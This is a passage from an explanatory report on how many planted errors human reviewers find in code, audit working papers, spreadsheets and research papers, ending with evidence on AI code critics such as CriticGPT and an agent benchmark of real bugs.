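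Code readers found about 56% of the faults where code was missing and 54% of those where code was wrong. They probably did as well on omissions because they had the specification and so knew what the code should contain. Structural testers, who chose their inputs by looking at the existing code, found only 39% of the omissions.

Detection rates varied just as much from program to program. The professionals found about 75% of the faults in a set of routines for handling lists, 47% in the text program and 28% in a database of references. The list routines were probably easier because four of their seven faults look like the same misunderstanding repeated in different places, so anyone who understood one would soon see the others.

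The differences between people were as large as those between bugs. In Basili and Selby's experiment, individuals found anywhere from none to all of the faults in a single program, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Hetzel's best performers found two to three times as many bugs as the worst.

Years of experience explain little of the difference between reviewers. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the correlation between years of professional work and faults found was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The most senior group, with an average of 15 years in the profession, found 5.0 faults per program, and the most junior professionals found 3.9. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, years of professional experience did not predict who would find the vulnerability once the researchers controlled for other factors. People who reviewed code often were more likely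 to find it, as were those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

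## How many planted errors do auditors and spreadsheet checkers find?

Auditors who review a colleague's work seldom find more than half of the errors planted in it, although reviewing is a large part of their job. People who check spreadsheets find about 60% on average, but the test spreadsheets are small and simple.

### How audit firms check their own work

Auditors check whether a company's financial statements are right. Staff auditors, the most junior members of the team, do much of the detailed testing, such as comparing a sample of payments with the invoices. They record their work and conclusions in *working papers*. A more experienced auditor, called a senior, reviews the papers, and then a manager does.

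Bamber and Ramsay (2001) estimate in *Research Summary 13* that this work takes more than half of a manager's working hours. A later paper, *Coaching Today's Auditors*, cites research estimating that it takes up to 30% of a supervisor's time, with about a fifth of that spent coaching juniors.

To test auditors, researchers plant errors in working papers they write for an invented client. They usually distinguish two types of error. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) defines a *mechanical error* as a wrong calculation or a number copied incorrectly from elsewhere in the file. It defines a *conceptual error* as a misapplied audit procedure or a wrong conclusion from its results, for example when a test calls for more work and nobody does it. Reviewers need little judgement to spot mechanical errors but a good deal to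 spot conceptual ones.

*The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development* (Carrasco, 2016) lists the eight errors planted in an audit file on the investments of a fictional canoe company. Five are mechanical, including a proposed correction to the accounts with its debit and credit reversed and a page the preparer had not signed. The other three are conceptual. In one, the preparer signed off the year-end check on some short-term debt after checking what the company had paid for it but not its value at year-end.

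The line between the two types of error is blurry. In one error that Carrasco classes as mechanical, the preparer corrected the accounts for interest but forgot the interest on the short-term debt. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know that the debt accrues interest and that the accounts should include it.

### What share do reviewers find?

Carrasco used 67 accounting master's students as stand-ins for new staff auditors. They had an average of seven and a half weeks of audit experience and found an average of one error in eight. Carrasco scored generously, counting an error as found even if the reviewer only asked for more work on the point or wanted to discuss it. The best group, which had prepared a similar file beforehand and worked with someone playing an audit manager in the room, found an average of 1.57 errors, or about 20%.

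Working auditors do better. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 audit seniors from an international firm, with an average of 33 months in auditing, reviewed a search for unrecorded liabilities (bills a company owes but has left out of its accounts). The file contained three planted errors. The preparer had mixed up details of the sampled invoices, failed to note that an expense should be split between two periods, and left out a payment large enough to require testing. The seniors found an average of 1.17 of the three errors, or 39%.

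Nearly all the seniors had prepared or reviewed this kind of test before. Seniors with more audit experience found more errors, but those who had reviewed this particular test before found fewer than their general experience would predict. The researchers suspect overconfidence, and *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that reviewers are too sure of their judgements about errors.

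#### 50% or 75%?

Both results fit the summary that Gold and colleagues gave in 2010. They wrote that reviewers rarely find more than 50% of planted errors, even in highly simplified experiments, and that the rate is under 50% in somewhat more realistic ones. (The two statements are so close that they don't tell us how much realism lowers the rate.)

The same paper also cites a 75% detection rate for reviewers who specialize in an industry and are looking for errors common in it. This figure and the one for more realistic settings come from the same experiment, reported in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002). The two figures are compatible because the experiment tested auditors both inside and outside their own industry, and those working outside it were not effective at detecting errors, which would lower the overall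 rate.

Large firms organize their review teams by industry, so the specialists' 75% may be closer to normal practice than an average that includes people working outside their field. But that figure is for common errors, which a specialist has probably seen many times. Auditors probably do worse on errors that are unusual in their industry, just as the code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment did worse on the less familiar security bug.

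### Juniors catch the sums, managers the reasoning

Auditors of different ranks miss different kinds of errors. Ramsay (1994) found that seniors were better than managers at detecting mechanical errors, while managers were better at detecting conceptual ones. Harding and Trotman (1999), in *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found the same pattern one rank lower, with staff auditors better than seniors at detecting mechanical errors and worse at detecting conceptual ones. The usual explanation is that auditors organize their knowledge of errors differently as they advance, though Harding (2010), in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*, noted that nobody had yet tested this.

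Carrasco's students found about 10% of the mechanical errors and 17% of the conceptual ones. This doesn't obviously fit the pattern, since one might expect beginners to do better on mechanical errors, but those errors may have been harder to spot. Ramsay's results and Harding and Trotman's are more informative because they compare reviewers of different ranks on the same errors.

In Harding and Trotman's study, a staff auditor and a senior together found more errors than two seniors or two staff auditors, as we would expect if the two ranks miss different errors. This is better evidence for mixing ranks than a comparison between a pair and a single reviewer, since two people nearly always find more errors than one person does.

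Part of the benefit can disappear when the reviewers work as a team. Owhoso and colleagues pooled the findings of seniors and managers who had worked individually, and compared these *nominal teams* with real ones. Within their own industry, the real teams found fewer mechanical errors than the nominal teams but did as well on conceptual errors. Outside it, they found fewer of both. Perhaps each member of a real team leaves some of the dull checking to the other.

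#### Should each rank stick to what it does best?

Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, found that reviewers who looked for only one kind of error were significantly less accurate than those who looked for everything. They tested 35 managers and 39 seniors, half of whom did a specialized review. Seniors in that half looked only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones, as the professional literature of the 1990s advised.

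Bamber and Ramsay report in their 2001 summary that specialized reviews also took more time on average and had a higher error rate, and they recommend that seniors and managers both do full reviews. The summary describes a 2000 paper that also had 35 managers and 39 seniors, so the two papers probably report the same experiment. The case against specialization is therefore weaker than it would be with two separate studies.

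This result seems to conflict with Chauvin and colleagues' study, in which beginners did well when they also had only certain things to check. But those beginners had to answer a specific question about each one. Auditors told to look for conceptual errors get no such questions and are only allowed to ignore the sums. Ignoring them may even hurt, because a wrong sum can lead a reviewer to the faulty reasoning behind it.

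### Checking spreadsheets

In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues planted eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and gave it to 113 MBA students, who found about half of the errors. Students with a printed copy found more errors than those who had only a screen, but took longer.

Some of the students could see the formulas behind the numbers, and others saw only the results. Seeing the formulas made no discernible difference. Galletta and colleagues also tried a printout with each formula in small type under its result. It didn't help people find errors, but it seemed to reduce the number of correct items they wrongly marked as errors.

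Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing the software. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that in an earlier experiment by Galletta's group, people with accounting expertise found more errors than others, while people with spreadsheet expertise only found them faster. This is consistent with the results for the auditors who did well only in their own industry.

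Panko gives an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, but detection rates vary widely between errors. Panko cites a 2004 study by Anderson, in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, and half of the 14 errors had detection rates below 40%. More than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

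If no error had a detection rate above 60%, these figures mean Anderson's average was at most about 44%, well below Panko's 60%. For comparison, Panko reports that proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones.

#### How many errors are left?

A checker who finds 60% of the errors may still leave a spreadsheet that gives the wrong answer. In 14 experiments in which people built spreadsheets on their own, an average of 3.9% of the cells were wrong, according to Panko. At that rate, a spreadsheet with 100 separate formulas has about four errors, and the checker leaves one or two of them. If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is present is:

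before checking: 1 − (1 − 0.039)^100 ≈ 98%

after checking: 1 − (1 − 0.039 × 0.4)^100 ≈ 79%

A second checker who independently found 60% of the remaining errors would lower the chance to about 47%. A real second checker would probably help less, because people tend to miss the same errors. An error that only 10% of people find will get past two independent checkers about 81% of the time. Meeting as a group may not help much either, since groups in one of Panko's experiments mostly pooled what their members had already found.

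Powell and colleagues describe a comparison of five software auditing tools, the best of which found over 80% of the planted errors. However, the researcher who ran the tools knew where the errors were, and a user who didn't might have overlooked some of the warnings.

### From the laboratory to a real audit

Nobody knows what share of errors reviewers catch in real audits. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* explains that most studies of real audits rely on errors auditors detected and recorded in their working papers, so these studies can't count the errors auditors missed. Gold and colleagues point out that inspection reports by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, show that some errors get past a firm's own review. But the reports don't show what share of errors does.

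The laboratory rates may understate the share of errors a whole audit finds, since most of them come from one person reading a file once. If a senior and a manager each independently find half of the errors, together they find 75%. Real reviewers may also know the client from earlier years, and they can ask the preparer about puzzling entries.

Errors are also harder to find in real audits because the files are longer and the preparers know who will review them. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman, 2005) found strong evidence that auditors tailor their workpapers to the reviewer's preferences. The same auditors were less aware that their own juniors did this when preparing workpapers for them. Workpapers written to please a particular reviewer may well draw attention away from their weak points, even if nobody intends that.

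A missed error in the working papers doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. A missing signature changes none of the company's figures, while an untested year-end value could conceal a serious misstatement. An average that counts each of these as one error is a poor guide to how often the published accounts are wrong.

Powell and colleagues doubt that laboratory results apply to spreadsheets in everyday use, which are usually larger and more complex. The people who build these tend to know the subject better. Users may also have corrected some errors over the years, in which case those that remain are likely to be harder to find.

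Detection rates also depend on the types of error planted. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of the errors people made while building a spreadsheet were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical, such as typing mistakes or pointing to the wrong cell. Powell and colleagues cite another experiment in which checkers detected mechanical errors most easily, followed by logic errors and omissions. A tester who plants mostly mechanical errors will therefore get a higher detection rate than the same checkers would reach on the errors people actually make.

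Finally, an auditor who notices an error has to be willing to report it. Participants in a planted-error test have no reason to keep quiet, but at work a report can embarrass a colleague or the supervisor who has already approved the file. Gold and colleagues studied this with more than 190 auditors from firms in Germany. In their scenario, the auditor finds an error, either their own or a colleague's, after the detailed review is over, and it suggests that the client's accounts are materially wrong. Some participants read that their office treated mistakes as something to learn from, and others read that it blamed people for them.

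Auditors in the blaming office were less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. In the open office, the difference was not significant. The office climate affected willingness to report mechanical errors but not conceptual ones. These auditors had not been assigned to review the file, and a formal reviewer may feel more obliged to speak up.

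## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps them find more?

Reviewers miss many errors because they are checking for something else. Telling them what to look for takes almost no effort, and in one experiment the detection rate rose from 12% to 54% when reviewers were told. Adding reviewers also helps, but less than a calculation that treats them as independent would suggest, because they tend to miss the same errors.

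### Checking for something else

In the 2021 experiment on unchecked input, developers who got a warning about a vulnerability also got a second look at the code, so either could have helped them. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a security instruction without the second look. In that experiment, 150 developers received 160 lines of Java code for registering users with a web service, with two planted vulnerabilities. After a database error, the program wrote the user's e-mail address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break.

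The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The second read that the researchers were interested in security issues and was given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups read the same text and also had to work through a security checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, and the other's had seven chosen to fit this code.

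| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and seven-question checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The 68% is 28 out of 41, for which the paper misprints 61%.)

In the study by Braz and colleagues, the three instructed groups together had a detection rate of 54% across both vulnerabilities, about four and a half times the uninstructed group's 12%. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made detection eight times as probable, but their figure is again an odds ratio. Odds are hits divided by misses. The instructed groups had 127 hits and 107 misses, and the uninstructed group had 8 hits and 58 misses, so the instructed groups' odds were between eight and nine times as high.

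Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, even though both checklists had questions that pointed to the planted vulnerabilities. By contrast, beginners did well with a form in Chauvin and colleagues' study. But nobody had asked the journals' reviewers in that study to check for the same gaps, so much of the form's benefit may have come from asking people to look for them. The developers also didn't always use their checklists as intended, and a few read them only after finishing the review.

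#### Attention or knowledge?

Afterwards, the researchers showed participants both vulnerabilities and asked why they had missed them. In the uninstructed group, the most common reason for missing the password in the log was a focus on things other than security. This reason came up nine times in that group and once in the group given only the instruction. The only uninstructed reviewer who found this vulnerability worked at a bank that e-mails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

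For MD5, by contrast, the reason people in both groups gave most often for missing it was a lack of knowledge or experience. One person with a checklist had considered MD5 and thought it was a good choice. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the password in the log, but review time had no significant effect on finding MD5. People's explanations of their own mistakes aren't very reliable, but here they fit the other results. Attention and time help much more with errors that reviewers would recognize on sight than with ones they don't know are errors.

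Teaching reviewers what they need to know takes longer than giving them an instruction. The short training in the BMJ trial helped only slightly. For simple errors, practice at doing the work may help more. Carrasco found that people who had prepared basic audit work themselves then found more planted mechanical errors in someone else's.

An instruction to focus on security might also make reviewers worse at finding other bugs. Braz and colleagues couldn't have detected this because they had removed every other known problem from the code. In Bamber and Ramsay's study, auditors told to look for only one kind of error did worse than those who looked for everything, so the risk is worth taking seriously. One way to avoid it is to ask for a separate security review after the ordinary one.

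### When reviewers like the result

Reviewers find fewer errors in a paper with a positive result than in the same paper without one. Emerson and colleagues (2010) made up a trial in which all patients got an antibiotic before joint or spine surgery and half also got it for 24 hours afterwards. They wrote one version in which one treatment worked better and another in which there was no clear difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the two versions were otherwise identical, with the same five subtle errors. The reviewers had agreed to receive a test paper during the year, but didn't know which one it was.

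The researchers got reviews from 210 people at two orthopedic journals. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 of the five errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive version. Reviewers also rated the positive version's methods higher, although the two methods sections were identical, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors. About 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. Most of that gap came from one journal, and the gap at the other was not statistically significant.

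Reviewers who like a result may check the paper less carefully, or they may notice just as many errors but report fewer, since someone who wants a paper published has little reason to list its flaws. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a welcome result accounts for only a small part of what reviewers miss, because those who read the no-difference version still reported only 17% of the errors.

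The language a paper is written in may have a similar effect. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about a study in which Scandinavian reviewers read a paper either in English or in their own language. Those who read it in English rated it as stronger and missed more of the planted errors. English may have made the paper seem more prestigious, but errors may also be harder to spot in a foreign language.

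### Looking in the wrong place

An auditor can't give every account the same attention, and a dishonest client may try to influence which ones get the most. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) tested two ways of doing this on 76 auditors. The auditors looked for errors in the accounts of a fictional packaging company, mainly by comparing the latest figures with the previous two years'. The company had understated its pay costs by about $450,000, which helped it meet analysts' profit forecast.

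In half of the files, Luippold baited the auditors with two easier errors of about the same size, one in depreciation and one in goodwill. Management also hinted to half of the auditors that these accounts were risky, because the person in charge of them had left and the replacement had little accounting experience. The table shows how many auditors found the error in the pay costs.

| | No easy errors planted | Two easy errors planted |
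|---|---|---|
| No hint from management | 29% | 29% |
| Management hints at risk in the bait accounts | 7% | 44% |

The easy errors alone did not change how likely auditors were to find the error in the pay costs, even though 83% of the auditors whose files contained easy errors found at least one. These auditors apparently kept looking, unlike the reviewers Greenhalgh describes, who stop once they have found enough. But an auditor can't dismiss a whole set of accounts with a quick paragraph, the way a reviewer can reject a paper.

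The hint seemed to work only when it led auditors to accounts without errors, perhaps because finding those accounts clean reassured them about the rest. When the accounts did contain errors, the hint backfired, and Luippold suggests that these auditors then examined the other figures more closely.

The groups were small, however, with the 7% being one auditor out of 15 and the 44% being seven out of 16. The difference is statistically significant. But on Luippold's main measure, which also penalizes false alarms, the hint made no significant difference, whether or not the easy errors were there.

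The table leaves out auditors who flagged five or more accounts without errors. Working back from the published rates gives 11 such auditors, seven of whom found the error in the pay costs. That is a much higher share than in any group in the table, and it shows how easily a reviewer can raise the detection rate by flagging more.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Most of the evidence comes from *visual search*, in which people say whether a picture contains a target, such as a gun in a scan of a suitcase. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to the effect in 2005. Since then, experiments have raised the share of targets that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40% just by making targets rarer (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92%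 of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People became more reluctant to say that a target was there, which leads to more misses and usually to fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably decline. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect about as much as novices did. The average effect may be overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results.

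#### Does this apply to reading?

The findings from visual search experiments probably apply to reviewing to some extent, but they don't justify using the same numbers. The experiments used letters, shapes, objects, medical images and luggage. Someone looking for a gun knows roughly what it looks like, while a reviewer has to understand a passage before seeing that it is wrong.

Another difference is that reviewers rarely find out what they missed. The effect of rarity was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right, so it may be weaker for reviewers. Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect in some categorization tasks, because people begin to count borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who finds little wrong with a paper might likewise start reporting nitpicks.

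If the effect carries over, planted-error tests overestimate how well reviewers find errors in work that has few of them, since a test paper may contain as many as 23.

#### Planting targets as a remedy

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the effect of rarity, and most have failed. Showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at yet didn't help, and making them wait before answering didn't remove the effect. Adding targets that the researchers already know about has worked better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays had one. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays, at least half of them with a T, and gave the correct answer after each. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier experiment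 by Wolfe and colleagues also raised detection by adding bursts of frequent targets, but it increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, which projects fake guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. A journal or software team could plant errors in ordinary work for the same reason. But Becker and colleagues also had people search for Ts and Os at the same time, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Planting wrong sums in a paper might therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong sums but not much better at finding missing control groups.

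### Too sure of having found them

Reviewers who think they have found nearly everything have little reason to look again. Basili and Selby's professionals overestimated how many faults they had found. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* tested whether experience makes auditors better judges of their own reviews by measuring *calibration*, or how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Staff and senior auditors were both overconfident, with no difference between the ranks or between mechanical and conceptual errors.

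Panko suggests a simple explanation in the 2016 review of spreadsheet research. People know about the errors they fix, but they don't know how many remain. When asked whether their work might contain an error, spreadsheet developers often replied that they had spent too much time testing it for that to be likely.

This shows that reviewers are overconfident, but not how many errors they miss because of it. To find out, a researcher would have to make some reviewers less confident and see whether they find more errors.

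Reviewers can follow fixed rules instead of judging for themselves when they have done enough. Panko recommends that people inspecting code work for no more than about an hour at a time, at about 100 lines an hour. In longer or faster sessions, they find fewer errors.

### Why three reviewers don't find 95%

Pooling the findings of several reviewers is the most obvious way to catch what one of them missed. How much should it help? Suppose that each reviewer works independently and has the same probability p of finding any given error. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p, and n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of errors that they find together is therefore:

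pooled detection rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An experiment in Panko's (1999) *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* lets us check this formula. Sixty students each inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, then met in 20 groups of three to inspect it again. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. The formula predicts that three students together would find 1 − 0.37^3, or 95%. The groups found 83%, so they missed more than three times as many errors as predicted.

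The meetings can't explain the shortfall. Only one group lost an error that a member had found, and with 20 groups and eight errors each, that lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. The groups also found no errors that a member hadn't already found alone, much as in the experiments on software inspection meetings, so merging the students' separate lists would have worked just as well.

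The formula fails because it assumes that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose half the errors in a spreadsheet are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of finding each easy error and a 31% chance of finding each hard one. The average reviewer still finds 63% of the errors. Three reviewers together find almost all of the easy errors but only 67% (1 − 0.69^3) of the hard ones. Overall, they find 84%, very close to what Panko's groups achieved.

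| Reviewers | If all errors are equally hard | Easy half | Hard half | Easy and hard together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 31% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | nearly 100% | 52% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | nearly 100% | 67% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | nearly 100% | 84% | 92% |

We don't know whether Panko's eight errors divided up like this, and other mixtures of easy and hard errors would give a similar result. But Panko found that some types of error were especially difficult, and that working in groups helped most with those. The table shows the same pattern. The first reviewer finds nearly all the easy errors, so almost everything the others add comes from the hard half.

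Adding reviewers doesn't help catch an error that none of them can recognize. If ten developers all believe that MD5 is safe, all ten will approve its use.

#### Choosing reviewers who miss different things

Pooling works best when reviewers tend to miss different kinds of errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 95% of the errors in the sums and 31% of those in the reasoning, and another does the reverse. If the two kinds of error are equally common, each reviewer finds 63% overall. Both miss the same error 0.05 × 0.69, or about 3%, of the time, so together they find 97%. Two reviewers with the same strengths would together find only 76%.

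Real reviewers differ much less than this, but the principle fits Harding and Trotman's finding that a staff auditor and a senior auditor together found more errors than two auditors of the same rank. It also applies to AI reviewers, so pooling different systems can find more errors than running one of them again.

Merging the lists also combines everyone's false alarms. A meeting can still help remove these. According to Panko, software teams came to use inspection meetings mainly to decide which reported errors were real and how serious they were.

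## How well do AI critics find bugs in code?

In tests from October 2026, the best AI critics caught between 70% and 80% of the known bugs in proposed changes to public software projects. When critics had to search a whole project, the best found only 21% of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had shown that a critic trained largely on planted bugs could catch more planted bugs than the programmers the company paid to review code.

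### CriticGPT

In June 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 it had trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. It reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and writes a comment under each quote.

AI critics often make dubious complaints alongside useful ones. In one example, ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder /safedir. Its function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name, such as /safedir2. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the question had not mentioned writing.

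#### Training on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained the critic in four steps:

1. A contractor edited a piece of ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs, and described each one as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own descriptions. For each critique, the contractor rated whether it mentioned the planted bugs, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or hallucinated problems, and how good it was overall.
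3. The researchers trained a *reward model*, which reads a critique and predicts how highly contractors would rank it.
4. They trained the critic by reinforcement learning. The critic wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring critiques more likely.

Contractors agreed much more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a bug planted in the code. They often disagreed about critiques of unaltered code. Style can sway a rater, as can an obscure claim the rater can't check, and a rater may not notice that a critique leaves out the worst problem in the code. A rater who knows about a planted bug knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

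Consistent rankings give the reward model a clearer pattern to learn. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse on both planted bugs and natural errors. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the raters caused this, though they did not test it separately.

By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few planted bugs as the trained critic.

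#### Choosing among 28 critiques

After this training, the critic was rather cautious. Its comments were more often right than ChatGPT's, but it left more problems out. To get longer critiques without too many extra false alarms, the researchers added a search procedure that they call *Force Sampling Beam Search*:

- A program opens a quotation mark for the critic, which forces it to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. The critic does this four times, producing four different critiques.
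- The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
- The program opens another quotation at the end of each of these two, so the critic has to find something more to comment on. Four continuations of each make eight new critiques, and the program again keeps the best two.
- After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The winner is the one with the highest total score:

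total score = reward + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 1.0, and a critique with five comments has a reward of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores 1.2 and the long one scores 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the short one scores 1.6 and the long one scores 1.9. A larger bonus therefore selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false alarms and nitpicks.

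This method lets OpenAI change the bonus without retraining the critic. The researchers tried four settings, which gave an average of two to five comments, and mostly used the one that gave four. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have required a separate set of ratings and a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

#### The critic against the contractors

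The contractors who reviewed code for comparison came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per task. They could run the code and look things up.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these contractors did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. The contractors had tried to plant bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, so the choice of bugs did not favor the models.

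McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' low scores, in order of importance: the contractors wrote fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers add that some people could surely beat the models, and that their contractors represent the people OpenAI employed for this work rather than the best reviewers available.

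The first of these reasons is similar to Greenhalgh's objection to the BMJ experiment, that reviewers may notice more than they write down. It also means that part of the critic's lead came from making more claims, because critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug.

The researchers also tested the critic on natural errors, using answers that a contractor had marked down for a clear mistake during ChatGPT's ordinary training. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of these comparisons, but preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The lead was probably smaller on natural errors partly because a person had already caught each one, so they were easier for people.

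CriticGPT reported more hallucinated problems and nitpicks than contractors did, but fewer than ChatGPT. To test whether people could remove these, the researchers gave some contractors a CriticGPT critique to start from. These assisted contractors often deleted comments but added new ones less often. Their critiques covered the problems about as fully as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks, though still more than those of contractors working alone. Raters preferred the assisted contractors' critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60% of comparisons, which was no better than CriticGPT did by itself.

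#### Where CriticGPT fell short

In one experiment, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% of them such a low rating.

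This suggests that the critic helps people notice errors they would otherwise miss, but the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these may have been worse to begin with. A confident critique may also have persuaded some contractors to mark down a good answer.

Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming puzzle was correct, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers think this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique.

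Most of the code in these tests was short, and the critic could not look at other files. Because it was trained on planted bugs, the critic also learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. McAleese and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better ChatGPT.

### Real bugs from project histories

Most current AI critics are *agents*, which can open and search other files in the project and run code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested ten models as review agents on CRBugBench, a collection of 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed.

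In half of the tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the developers merged the change into the project. In the other half, the bug was found only after the merge, and the researchers traced the fix back to the change that introduced the bug.

The agents received the project as it stood at the time and were not told that the change contained a bug. They ranked their comments by severity. A majority vote among three models from different companies determined whether any comment described the known bug. The researchers checked 40 of these decisions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with them.

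The best agent ran on Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. Its first five comments included the known bug in 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. The Opus 5 agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of those discovered only after merging. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

The table shows how often the known bug was among an agent's first one, three or five comments, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark.

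| Model | Comments per review | First comment | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 47% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 54% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 30% | 42% | 44% |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the detection rate for five comments rose by 24 percentage points, but the rate for the first comment rose by only six. Opus 5 also writes nearly three times as many comments, so some of the progress comes from longer reviews. Another experiment helps show how much. When asked for more comprehensive reviews, Opus 4.8 wrote almost five comments on average and its detection rate rose from 58% to 64%, closing about two fifths of the gap to Opus 5.

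CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so we don't know how many of the additional comments are worth reading. Its answer key also has a few mistakes. In a hand check of 40 bugs, three were not real bugs that a reviewer could have found. If that share holds across the benchmark, a perfect reviewer would score only a little above 90%.

The benchmark doesn't measure how good human reviewers are either, because the researchers built it so that they found exactly half of the bugs. The human reviewers and Opus 5 together found 82.1%, but this figure depends on the same design, since it is the half the humans found plus 64.2% of the half they missed.

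#### Which bugs do the agents miss?

The agents did best on severe bugs that a reader can see in the changed lines. To find the other, hidden bugs, a reviewer has to read elsewhere in the project, know how an outside library behaves, or run the code. Yang and colleagues estimate that the odds of detection are 2.6 times as high for a visible bug as for a hidden one, other things being equal. An agent that finds half of the hidden bugs would therefore find about 72% of the visible ones.

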